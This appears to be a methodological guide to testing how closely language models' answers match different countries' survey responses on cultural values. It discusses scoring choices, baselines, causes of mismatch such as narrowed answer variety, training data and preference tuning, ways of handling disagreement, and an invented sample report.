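A stricter baseline for a test of cultural values could be the average distribution of answers in all countries except the one being tested. If a model matches Egyptians' answers no better than that average does, its score is no evidence that it knows anything about Egypt in particular. This baseline would be especially informative for sensitive questions, since a model may do well on a question only because people answer it similarly everywhere.

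### Choosing and correcting a score

Which score to use depends on what the model has to do:

| Aim | What the model gives | Main score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe its default values | Repeated answers with neutral framing | Partial credit, corrected for the ceiling, and the direction of the difference from people's average | The same model's score for other countries |
| Answer as members of a group | Repeated answers from many personas | Wasserstein distance, the spread of the answers and, for whole questionnaires, joint agreement | Demographic lookup |
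| Predict a group's response distribution | A percentage for each option | Wasserstein distance, or total variation for unordered options | Average distribution in other countries |
| Predict the most common answer | One answer | Exact match, corrected for the ceiling | Most common answer in other countries |

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out that the choice between distance measures can be arbitrary. A researcher should therefore choose the main score before running the test and report a second one beside it, so that readers can see whether the gap between sensitivity tiers disappears or reverses under the second score.

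The ceiling correction for exact match and partial credit is

corrected score = (score − score for guessing) / (ceiling − score for guessing)

The corrected score becomes unstable when people are almost evenly divided. If they split 28/26/24/22, the ceiling is 0.28 and guessing scores 0.25, so a change of 0.01 in the raw score moves the corrected score by about 0.33. Summing the formula's numerators and denominators separately across all the questions in a tier, then dividing the totals, avoids this problem. If half of people answer 1 and half answer 10, every answer earns the same partial credit, so the question adds nothing to either sum. Scoring that question requires comparing the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of people's answers.

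When a test compares distributions, the human split-half baseline serves as the ceiling. Researchers randomly split the respondents in half, score one half against the other as if it were a model, and repeat this about 1,000 times. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), the Wasserstein distance between halves was 0.05 on a questionnaire about belief in a just world. The distance between models and people averaged 0.19 across many settings, and 95 per cent of the settings fell between 0.04 and 0.36. Some settings therefore matched people as well as people matched each other, while others produced distances about seven times as large.

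The range between guessing and the best expected result is often narrow, so raw scores make models look better than they are. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), spreading guesses evenly over the options gave a distance of about 0.2, and the variability of the human data gave about 0.1. A model with a distance of 0.15 would have an alignment score of 0.85 on Santurkar and colleagues' scale, but it would be only halfway between guessing and the best expected result.

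Scores that are correlations need one more step, because half a sample is noisier than a whole one. If the halves correlate at *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full sample as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and the square root of that reliability is the correlation a perfect prediction could reach. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies this to rankings of survey questions. For the ranking by ideology, the halves correlated at only 0.35, which gives a reliability of 0.52 and a ceiling of 0.72. A model that reached 0.60 on that ranking would be at about 83% of the ceiling.

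Collecting only a few answers from a model also makes it score worse on contested questions than on settled ones, even if its answers follow people's distribution perfectly. If everyone answers 1, the model does too, and the Wasserstein distance is 0 for any number of answers. If half of people answer 1 and half answer 10, ten model answers will rarely split evenly, and the distance will average 0.12. With 100 answers, the average falls to 0.04. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) corrects for this by pooling the two sets of answers, dividing the pool at random 999 times, and subtracting the average distance between the random sets from the observed distance.

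Confidence intervals should account for every source of random variation. Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled the survey respondents 1,000 times and recalculated the distance each time. Their 95 per cent intervals were about 0.30 wide for groups of ten people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. They did not resample the model's 100 answers, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

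Researchers who compare sensitivity tiers by resampling questions and wordings, as in the earlier protocol, should also resample the survey respondents. To compare a model with a baseline, they should use the same resamples for both, as in Chen and colleagues' analysis, so that a draw of unusually hard questions affects both equally. A sensitive tier with 29 questions will usually give a wide interval even if the survey reached thousands of people, because more respondents don't make up for having few questions.

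## Finding out why a model's answers differ

Even after researchers account for refusals and choose a suitable score, a model's answers may differ from a country's for several reasons. The answers may vary too little, or the training text may contain little from that country. The developer may have trained the model towards other views, or the model may exaggerate a group's differences from others. These causes can all produce the same alignment score, but they leave different patterns in the answers and need different tests.

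### Answers that vary too little

Narrowing does the most damage on questions that divide people. Normalised entropy measures how divided they are:

entropy = −(sum over the options of *p* × log *p*) / log(number of options)

where *p* is the share of people who chose an option. The result is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people spread evenly over the options. On a two-option question, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47, a 75/25 split 0.81 and a 50/50 split 1. On a four-option question, a 55/25/15/5 split has an entropy of 0.80.

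*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. A model that spreads its prediction evenly over the options scores about 0 on average, and a perfect prediction scores 100. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as entropy rose, disappeared at about 0.8 and became a loss on the most divisive questions.

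This gives a way to predict where narrowing will matter. If all other answers are again grouped together, answers to Pew's question on whether homosexuality is morally wrong have an entropy of 1.00 in South Africa and 0.24 in Nigeria. Narrowing should lower a tuned model's score in South Africa but do little harm in Nigeria, as long as the model gives the majority answer. A model that does badly in both countries has some other problem.

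The crossover doesn't show that base models have better information about divided societies. Suppose one model predicts a 55/45 split on every question and another predicts 90/10. If people split 95/5, the first model is off by 40 points and the second by 5. If people split 55/45, the second is off by 35 and the first is exactly right, without using any information about the question. The best base model in SimBench scored only 15.9, so base models' predictions were on average not much better than an even spread across the answer options.

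Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to write percentages. They chose the method that suits each type of model, but the comparison therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the method. In their analysis, tuning helped on average, with a gain of 6.46 points that they attribute to better instruction following and a loss of 1.74 points from less varied predictions.

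### Describing opinions but not sampling them

A model may state fairly accurately what percentage of a group gives each answer, yet produce almost no variety when it answers as the group's members. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When they asked it to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it answered A in all 200 separate calls, although it gave 70 and 30 when they asked it to write down the distribution.

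The second task was easy because the prompt stated the percentages. A more informative test used 100 questions from Pew's American polls. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different Americans and pooled the answers. The total variation distance from the real respondents' answers was 0.46. Asking once for the percentages, with no personas, reduced the distance to 0.22. Chen and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show a similar difference, so the problem is not limited to older models.

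They also asked the same persona some questions 50 times each. In 57 per cent of cases, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. One real person might be that consistent too, but a description based on race, sex, age, education, income and party fits many people who disagree with one another.

The cause is the probabilities the model uses to pick each answer. In some of the artificial tasks, the most probable option was about a million times as likely as the next. Researchers can flatten such differences by raising the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked. But turning odds of a million to one into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

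Jang and colleagues also measured how the problem changed over the course of training. For OLMo 2, whose developers have released every stage, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra training did not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mostly non-instruction text, including code, did slightly better than its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.54. Mistral 7B also got much worse after tuning that its developers describe as supervised, without human preference ratings, so preference tuning is not the only source of narrowing.

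When applications need separate answers from simulated people, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the wording and the order of the options between calls. This reduced the distance on the Pew questions by 21 per cent. But the added variety comes from the model's sensitivity to wording, so it is not evidence that the model has captured why people disagree.

Different models can also favour the same answer where people disagree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. Ten people chose the better action in each dilemma, and each model answered it 20 times. Where people split evenly, more than 91 per cent of a model's answers, on average, favoured the same action. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models from different families, agreement was still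 at least 83 per cent.

These results concern advice rather than cultural values, and the prompt told the models to commit to one action. A model that consistently recommends the option it rates higher is not failing to represent anyone. Ten people are also too few to show how divided a population is, since a sample of ten from a population split 70/30 would divide evenly about one time in ten. The study is better evidence that switching to another company's model may not bring a different view.

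To check for narrowing, a researcher can ask a model to answer a survey question repeatedly for one group, and also to estimate what percentage of that group would choose each answer. If the estimates match the survey but the repeated answers don't, the model has useful information about the group but doesn't reproduce its variety. If the estimates are wrong too, narrowing can't be the whole explanation.

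### What the training text contributed

Models learn much of what they know about a society's opinions from text, and that text comes disproportionately from some places. More than 93 per cent of GPT-3's training data was in English. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 in which an early version of GPT-3 summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works. The model turned an account of Australia's firearms policy into a warning about liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO texts kept the original values more often, which the researchers attributed to many countries having negotiated the wording.

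That version of GPT-3 had undergone little of the later training that shapes current models, so its changes to the texts are more likely to come from its data. But Johnson and colleagues judged the summaries by reading them, and they had no similar model with different training data to compare it with. A weak model can also distort a text simply because it summarises badly. The share of English in the training data doesn't show how much of it was American, since people in many countries write in English.

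A better test changes only the training data. AceGPT-Chat comes closest to this. Its extra Arabic training seems to have moved its answers nearer to those of Egyptians and further from those of Americans. Talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, differs from current models in more than its data. Local text alone does not seem to be enough, because extensive Korean training did not bring HyperCLOVA X's default answers close to those of Koreans.

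A developer's nationality is a poor substitute for information about the model's data. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's test on the importance of God, none of the three models, from the United States, Poland and China, gave answers closest to those of people in its own country. Slovaks stood in for Poles, whom Wave 7 did not cover. The Chinese model, Qwen3 4B, was furthest from Chinese respondents, at a distance of 0.436, compared with 0.348 from Americans and 0.286 from Slovaks. It mostly answered 7 or 8, while 52 per cent of Chinese respondents chose 1.

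If a developer doesn't disclose its training data, outsiders can't tell whether such a result comes from too little Chinese text, from text by Chinese people with unusual views, or from later training. They can still test a related claim on an open model by training one copy further on text from the country and another on the same amount of text from elsewhere, then comparing both copies' answers with those of people in the country. If only the first copy improves, missing information is a plausible cause. If both improve equally, the additional training helped for some other reason.

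### What developers and raters changed

Preference tuning can change which answers a model gives most often as well as how much they vary. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by David Rozado, who found that most conversational models gave left-leaning answers to political orientation tests, while their base versions were comparatively neutral. This suggests that developers introduced the lean after pretraining, although the base models may have scored near the centre only because they couldn't follow the test and picked options almost at random.

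A consistent lean is easiest to spot on questions where people agree, because narrowing should do little harm there. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, some leading models favoured the opposite action in 15 to 20 per cent of the dilemmas on which at least eight of the ten people agreed. In one dilemma, a manager who feared layoffs asked whether to admit that fear to a worried team. Nine of the ten people advised hiding it, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Several models shared this preference for expressing emotion, which could come from similar training text or from similar ideas about what makes a good response.

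Hu and colleagues suspect that training also makes models worse at simulating views their developers discourage. Even the best models did very badly at predicting people's answers on manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, often worse than guessing that answers were spread evenly across the options. But they did as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, and there is no obvious reason safety training would affect that. This part of the analysis included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the errors.

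Researchers often blame raters for a model's lean, but usually without evidence about who the raters were. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that raters considered moderate or positive answers about God safer than dismissive ones, and that this pushed Qwen away from the answers most Chinese people give. They have no data on Qwen's raters and did not test its base version. To show that Western raters were responsible, one would need to know where the raters lived, what instructions they received and how often they judged religious answers. A developer's written rules or a reward model could produce the same lean whatever the raters believed.

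Researchers can test how each training stage changes a model's answers by comparing its public versions from before and after that stage, using the same questions and the same method of reading answers. They should report agreement with people on the average answer separately from agreement on the variety of answers, since a stage may improve one and harm the other. To test the influence of raters, they could tune copies of the same model on preferences from two groups of raters given identical instructions. If the copies then differ on religion in the same way as the two groups, the raters are a likely cause. Outsiders can usually describe the lean of a closed commercial model but not determine which stage produced it.

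### Exaggerated differences between groups

A model can also err by exaggerating the differences between groups. People often do this when they judge a group by its most distinctive trait. About 10 per cent of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2 per cent worldwide, so red hair is distinctive of the Irish even though most of them don't have it.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, looked for this error in six models released between 2023 and 2024. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, mostly on seven-point scales, on which supporters of both parties had stated their own positions. The models had to place each party on the same scales. The researchers expressed the exaggeration as a number, γ:

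predicted Republican average = actual Republican average + γ × (actual Republican average − actual Democratic average)

Suppose Republicans average 4.5 and Democrats 3.5. An accurate prediction has a γ of 0. When people in the survey guessed, γ averaged 0.44, which would put Republicans at 4.94. GPT-4's average of 0.89 would put them at 5.39, and the average of 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro would put them at 6.16. Llama 3 8B was closest to the human guessers, at 0.59. How much the guesses exaggerated varied greatly between questions.

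Part of this gap may come from a difference in what was measured rather than from exaggeration. The models had to place the party, while the actual averages came from supporters describing themselves, and a party's politicians may be further from the centre than its voters. Comparing the models with human guessers is fairer, because the guessers also had to place the party.

Jeoung and colleagues then added a short warning about this kind of error to the prompt. GPT-4's score on a related index of stereotyping fell from 115 to 27, and most other models also improved, although Llama 3 8B got worse on the election questions. The warning contained no information about voters, which suggests that some of the problem arises in how models use what they have learned. But the index also falls when a model spreads its answers more evenly, so a lower value doesn't prove its predictions became more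 accurate.

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the differences within them. For example, it might have every Republican answer 6 and every Democrat answer 2, although both parties' supporters use the whole scale. Models can also understate the differences between countries. Models prompted in Arabic often gave identical answers for 14 countries. Perhaps the training text contains many descriptions of how American parties differ and few of how Iraqis differ from Sudanese people, but none of these studies tests that.

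The simplest check is to divide the difference between two groups in the model's answers by the difference between them in the survey. In Greece, 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women call homosexuality morally wrong, a difference of 20 points. If a model gives 60 and 10 per cent, its difference is 50 points and the ratio is 2.5. A ratio well above 1 indicates exaggeration, and one near 0 means the model barely distinguishes the groups. Control questions help show whether the model exaggerates regardless of topic.

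SimBench compared five models' predictions for whole populations with their predictions for specific groups on the same questions. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, but by only 1.2 for men and women. The comparison used the questions on which groups differed most, so these figures probably overstate the usual loss. They also don't show whether the models exaggerated the differences or missed them.

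### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If a model does badly because it lacks information about a country, training it on that country's survey answers should help. An improvement doesn't prove that missing information was the cause, because the training may have changed something else.

Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model, Bielik, on the most common answers that five groups of Americans had given to 236 questions unrelated to religion. They then asked it again about the importance of God. The distance between its answers and those of the five groups fell by 16.8 per cent on average. They took this as a sign that the model had learned patterns of American opinion that carried over to a new topic.

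The results for other countries suggest a simpler explanation. Bielik also came closer to Slovaks, by 10.4 per cent, but its average distance from Chinese groups rose by 50.2 per cent. Its answers had moved up the scale for everyone. When the researchers trained Qwen on Chinese answers in the same way, its match with four of the five Chinese groups got worse, and in the case they illustrate, its answers also moved up. Training seems to have pushed both models towards higher numbers, even though the data came from two quite different societies. Higher numbers would bring the models closer to Americans, many of whom answer 10, and further from Chinese people, whatever the models had learned about either country.

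A larger experiment shows that a better alignment score can come with less varied answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries in the World Values Survey. All six then matched other respondents better, by up to 11.9 points out of 100. But their diversity scores, which measure the average difference between a model's answers when it responds as people from different countries, fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. Real people scored 37.9.

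Part of this trade-off comes from how Zhang and colleagues scored the answers. They gave partial credit, which favours the median answer, so a model can gain points by giving everyone the same reply. After training, Gemma 2 used an average of 1.07 options per question, down from 2.48. Its higher score is therefore little evidence that it had learned how the 14 countries differ.

Giving less varied answers was not always a good way to earn points either. When asked about people of another nationality, 54 per cent of respondents said they trusted them somewhat, but nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a retreat to a safe middle option, but "trust somewhat" would have earned more partial credit because it was both the most common answer and the median.

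Zhang and colleagues repeated the training without the American and Australian respondents, and variety fell by similar amounts, so those two countries' answers did not cause the loss. They suggest that tuning confines cultural information to a small part of the network, because usually fewer than a tenth of the neurons that were most active before training were still among the most active afterwards. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous test of the cause. They also tested only supervised training, so preference tuning on cultural data might have a different effect.

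To use fine-tuning as a test for missing information, a researcher should train one copy of the model on the country's answers and a control copy on the same answers randomly reassigned between countries, then test both on new questions. If only the first copy's answers move closer to those of the country's people, without becoming less varied or matching other countries less well, it has probably learned something about that country. If the control improves just as much, it may have learned only the answer format or which answers are popular everywhere.

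### Matching symptoms to tests

Several causes can operate at once, so the table gives the cause to test first for each pattern.

| Pattern in the answers | Likely cause to test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The average is right, but answers vary too little, especially on divisive questions | Narrowing | Compare repeated answers with stated percentages for the same group |
| Stated percentages are wrong even where nearly everyone in the country agrees | Too little information about the country | Train copies of an open model on text from that country and from elsewhere |
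| Predictions for the country are good, but default answers lean the other way | Preference tuning or another choice by the developer | Compare the model's versions from each training stage, reading all answers the same way |
| Two groups differ more in the model's answers than in the survey | Exaggeration | Divide the model's difference by the survey's, and include control questions |
| Different countries get nearly the same answers | Too little information, or a tendency to give one answer to everyone | Ask for percentages by country, and compare them with the average of the other countries |
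| Fine-tuning raises the score but reduces variety | The model has settled on one popular or middle answer | Compare it with the best single answer to each question and with a control trained on reassigned answers |
| Fine-tuning helps one country and harms others | A general shift along the scale | Check whether answers moved in the same direction for every country |

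## Interpreting and reporting the result

Whether a difference between a model's answers and a country's is a fault depends on why they differ and on what a model should do when people disagree. The second question is itself in dispute.

### Whether a model should match local opinion

One argument for matching local opinion is that if nobody asks Egyptians how a model should answer questions about divorce, the people who train and rate the model decide for them. Zahraei and colleagues argue that developers already choose implicitly whether models express Middle Eastern values where these diverge from Western ones, without consulting the communities affected. They take no position on what the choice should be. Someone who values self-government can object to this lack of consultation even if they like the model's answers, because a country's people normally settle such matters for themselves.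 Matching local answers would also correct models' lean towards the views of secular, permissive societies.

*Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (2026) makes a related case based on influence. Its author worries that widely used models could gradually draw societies towards one set of values, and proposes a benchmark called SAIA. It would continually compare models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in each country, so that regulators could see which way models are shifting. The author acknowledges that the research doesn't prove this drift will happen. The argument also supports monitoring more than matching, since a regulator can want to know how far a model's answers are from a population's without wanting them to be the same.

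The self-government argument also has a weakness. Survey respondents told an interviewer what they thought of divorce, without voting on how a language model should answer other people in their society.

A more serious objection is that matching a majority can mean endorsing harm to a minority. In the World Values Survey, respondents rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Suppose a country's average answer is 3. If a test scores models by distance from the mean, a model that always answers 1 gets 0.78, while a model that always answers 3 gets 1.00 because it condones some violence. The average also pools the answers of husbands with those of wives, who bear the consequences. More generally, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that a model that gives opinions in proportion to their popularity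 will often give a harmful one if it is popular.

This objection is convincing for a model's default answers, but it doesn't apply to predictions. An organisation that runs women's shelters may need to know how many people condone domestic violence, and a model that understates the number doesn't help. A low score on questions about such violence is therefore a fault if the model was predicting people's answers, but might be welcome if it was giving its default answers.

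### Three kinds of pluralism

Many researchers reject the choice between a Western default and the local average. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could take account of disagreement:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of philosophy.
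- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism by asking whether a city should have more car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe the cases for expanding them, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving things as they are. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would answer with that priority. If 50, 30 and 20 per cent of residents held the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model would express the positions in those proportions.

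Overton pluralism seems the best fit for a user who asks an open question about a contested topic, because it leaves the judgment to the user. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. If a third of a country condones wife-beating, that view could qualify. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add restrictions, for example for safety, but someone has to choose those too. They also warn of false balance, where a model presents a weakly supported view as equal to a strong one.

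Steerable pluralism lets users ask for an Egyptian perspective without the model assuming that they want one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable pluralism, and also includes personalisation for individual users under the term. The risks are that developers must choose which perspectives to allow, and that a broad label such as "Egyptian" encourages stereotypes.

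Researchers need distributional pluralism to simulate a population, but it would be odd in ordinary conversation. If 30 per cent of people reject divorce, three in ten users would hear that it is wrong and the rest would hear that it is acceptable, and neither group would learn that people disagree.

The surveys and scores described so far test steerable and distributional pluralism. Testing Overton pluralism requires written answers and different measures, for which Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas:

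coverage = supported views that the model mentions / all supported views

validity = supported views that the model mentions / all views that the model mentions

Suppose that people in a country hold four views on divorce, and a model lists five views, three of which are among those four. Its coverage is 3/4, or 0.75, and its validity is 3/5, or 0.60. Coverage alone would not penalize a model for listing views that nobody holds.

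Little research has tested this for particular countries. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and a group of people for comparison. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those compared countries or subgroups. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to give several perspectives in one response.

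### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When it announced an earlier revision, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, "without promoting any particular agenda". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the relevant defaults, which include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. A 2025 press report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, says the company also wants to stop ChatGPT from acting as if it had personal political opinions, and criticises OpenAI for never defining the "bias" it says it is reducing.

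Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views. Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could have an outsized effect on society. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn off the default of balance on controversial topics, for example for debate practice. Claude may keep its opinions to itself, but Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

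These defaults are closest to Overton pluralism, and none of them is to give the majority answer of the user's country. This creates a problem for a test with neutral framing, because a question like "Is divorce justifiable? Answer with a number from 1 to 10" leaves no room for several perspectives. A model that follows its developer's rules might reasonably describe the disagreement and decline to pick a number, which the test would record as a refusal. If the researcher then forces a choice, the score measures how the model behaves when it can't follow its usual practice. Even an answer of 5 expresses a moderate view of divorce rather than neutrality.

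The other two framings conflict with the rules much less. Anthropic states that Claude is not lying when it plays a role at a user's request, which covers persona framing. In observer framing, the model has to state a fact about other people. Refusing to estimate how Jordanians answered a survey is therefore harder to defend under these rules than refusing to say whether divorce is acceptable.

Researchers who test default values should also collect written answers, and report how often the model describes several views, takes one side or declines to discuss the topic. They should not assume a model follows its published rules, since Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may not always match Claude's constitution.

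Developers' own tests of political even-handedness measure something different from alignment with a population's values. Anthropic tested several models with thousands of prompts across hundreds of political stances and reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) describes the aim as treating competing views with equal depth and engagement. A model could do this perfectly and still give default answers far from those of most Egyptians, so a good result on such a test doesn't contradict a low alignment score.

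### Whether surveys are the right test

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that testing cultural alignment by comparing models with survey statistics "goes astray". They understand a culture as whatever a group regards as its own. In their view, this often has little to do with class or education, which AlKhamissi and colleagues used to group respondents. Their example is fado, a style of Portuguese song that people enjoy whatever their education. They add that if the goal were to match one country's statistics, a model could handle only one culture.

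One alternative is a set of 327 questions about Portugal, written in Portuguese by nine students. Each has one short factual answer that anyone who grew up there should know, and ideally doesn't name the country, such as "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" The guidelines exclude questions about values, and give the example of asking who is right in the debate over legalising abortion.

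Branco and colleagues compared Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama fine-tuned for Portuguese, with the original Llama 70B. Gervásio answered 39.8 per cent of the questions correctly and Llama 25.7 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that the test can identify models specialised for a culture. But when they told the models to assume a Portuguese context, Llama scored slightly higher, with 63.3 per cent against Gervásio's 60.9. The original gap therefore seems to reflect which country each model assumed the questions were about, rather than how much it knew about Portugal. A model's default assumption about the country is worth measuring, but it is not evidence about the model's values.

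Branco and colleagues are right that an alignment score does not measure culture as a whole. A model could match Portuguese opinion on divorce and be unable to answer questions about fado, so researchers should say that they measured agreement on values or opinions. The other parts of the objection are weaker. If education makes no difference to an opinion, researchers can find that out with a survey. A model is limited to one culture only in its default answers, since a researcher can use persona or observer framing to ask the same model about many countries.

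Surveys also remain a good standard for prediction. Sorensen and colleagues mention simulating populations and trying out survey questions as uses that require a model to reproduce a population's answers. "What percentage of Portuguese respondents said that abortion is never justifiable?" has a single factual answer in a given survey, so it would meet the main requirement of Branco and colleagues' guidelines, even though the abortion debate itself does not.

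The meaning of a low score on sensitive questions therefore depends on the framing. The table applies only if the researcher has ruled out refusals, translation, the agreement ceiling and faulty survey data as explanations.

| Framing | What a low score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The model's default answers differ from those of people in the country | Whether they should match, and whether the model knows what people there think |
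| Persona | The model does not reproduce the answers of the people it plays | Whether it lacks the information or fails to use it |
| Observer | The model predicts people's answers badly | How it would answer if asked for its own view |

### How an average hides the problem

A single overall score can conceal a serious failure on sensitive questions. In the test by Zahraei and colleagues, 29 of the 864 questions were in the sensitive tier, or 3.4 per cent. If a model's score on those questions fell by 0.20, an average over all questions would fall by only 0.034 × 0.20, or about 0.007. The overall score can even rise, as in this invented comparison of two versions of a model:

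| Tier | Questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 47 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 788 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Sensitive | 29 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All questions | 864 | 0.742 | 0.744 |

A developer who looked only at the last row would conclude that the new version was slightly better. If the tiers were weighted equally, the average would show the fall, from 0.747 to 0.683. But each sensitive question would then count 27 times as much as a moderate one, which is hard to justify. Reporting the tiers separately, as Zahraei and colleagues do, avoids the need to choose weights.

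Averaging over people can hide errors in the same way. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups matches the overall figure of 50 per cent, although it is 60 percentage points off for each group. A small distance between distributions can also hide a missing opinion. If people split 70/20/10 across three answers and the model predicts 70/30/0, only a tenth of the answers are misplaced, but the model has left out a view that one person in ten holds. On a sensitive topic, that may be the view people find riskiest to express, so a report should list any answer that a substantial minority gave and the model never did.

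### A specimen report

The following report is invented, including the model and both countries. It is meant to test whether a model can represent and predict people's answers, so it omits neutral framing.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version 3.1, snapshot of 2 September 2026, no system prompt, temperature 1 |
| Dates of test | 14 to 18 September 2026 |
| Human reference | National surveys from 2018 (Country A, 1,200 people) and 2017 (Country B, 2,500 people), weighted |
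| Sensitivity tiers | 40 sensitive questions per country, each paired with a harmless one that has the same scale and a similar spread of human answers |
| Definition of sensitive | Most of 30 local raters expected people to refuse or hide their opinion; ratings finished before the test |
| Language | Each country's main language, with the survey's own translation; repeated in English |
| Persona framing | 100 answers per question, from five wordings, two option orders and ten repetitions |
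| Observer framing | A percentage for each option, averaged over the same wordings and orders |
| Refusals | People checked 200 responses from each tier, including apparent answers |

The results use two scores, a corrected score and a distance. The corrected score is partial credit for the model's median answer, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and the agreement ceiling is 1. Because it uses the median, it doesn't penalize the model for varying its answers. The bounds show how far the refused questions could move the corrected score, given that the worst possible answers would average -1. The distance is the Wasserstein distance between the model's whole response distribution and people's. By this measure, one half of the respondents differs from the other half by 0.02.

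| Country | Tier | Framing | Refused | Corrected score (bounds) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sensitive | Persona | 30% | 0.64 (0.15 to 0.75) | 0.24 |
| A | Harmless | Persona | 4% | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.74) | 0.21 |
| A | Sensitive | Observer | 5% | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.60) | 0.17 |
| A | Harmless | Observer | 2% | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.76) | 0.09 |
| B | Sensitive | Persona | 12% | 0.75 (0.54 to 0.78) | 0.20 |
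| B | Harmless | Persona | 3% | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.75) | 0.20 |
| B | Sensitive | Observer | 3% | 0.78 (0.73 to 0.79) | 0.09 |
| B | Harmless | Observer | 2% | 0.77 (0.73 to 0.77) | 0.09 |

With persona framing, the model's score in Country A is 0.09 lower on sensitive questions than on harmless ones. Refusals could explain this gap, because the bounds for the harmless questions lie entirely within those for the sensitive ones. With observer framing, the model refuses few questions and the gap grows to 0.18. The two sets of bounds no longer overlap, so refusals can't explain the gap. Resampling the questions, wordings and respondents gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.29 for it. The gap is 0.16 in English, so translation is probably not the main cause. The corresponding gap in Country B is -0.01, with an interval of -0.10 to 0.08.

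The distances are much larger with persona framing than with observer framing, even on harmless questions. This suggests a separate problem, probably that the model varies its answers too little when it role-plays people, whatever the topic.

The researcher could fairly conclude: "In September 2026, Model M predicted answers to sensitive questions less accurately than answers to comparable harmless questions in Country A. We found no such gap in Country B." The results would not support the claim that Model M does worse on sensitive topics in general, and they don't measure its default values. They also can't show whether the model lacks information about Country A or has learned false information about it.

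### Questions to ask about a published claim

- Which version of the model did the researchers test, and when? A result for GPT-3.5 says little about a model released in 2026.
- Which framing did they use, and does the conclusion fit it? A claim that a model "doesn't understand" a country needs more than its default answers.
- Who decided which questions were sensitive, by what definition, and before or after seeing the results?
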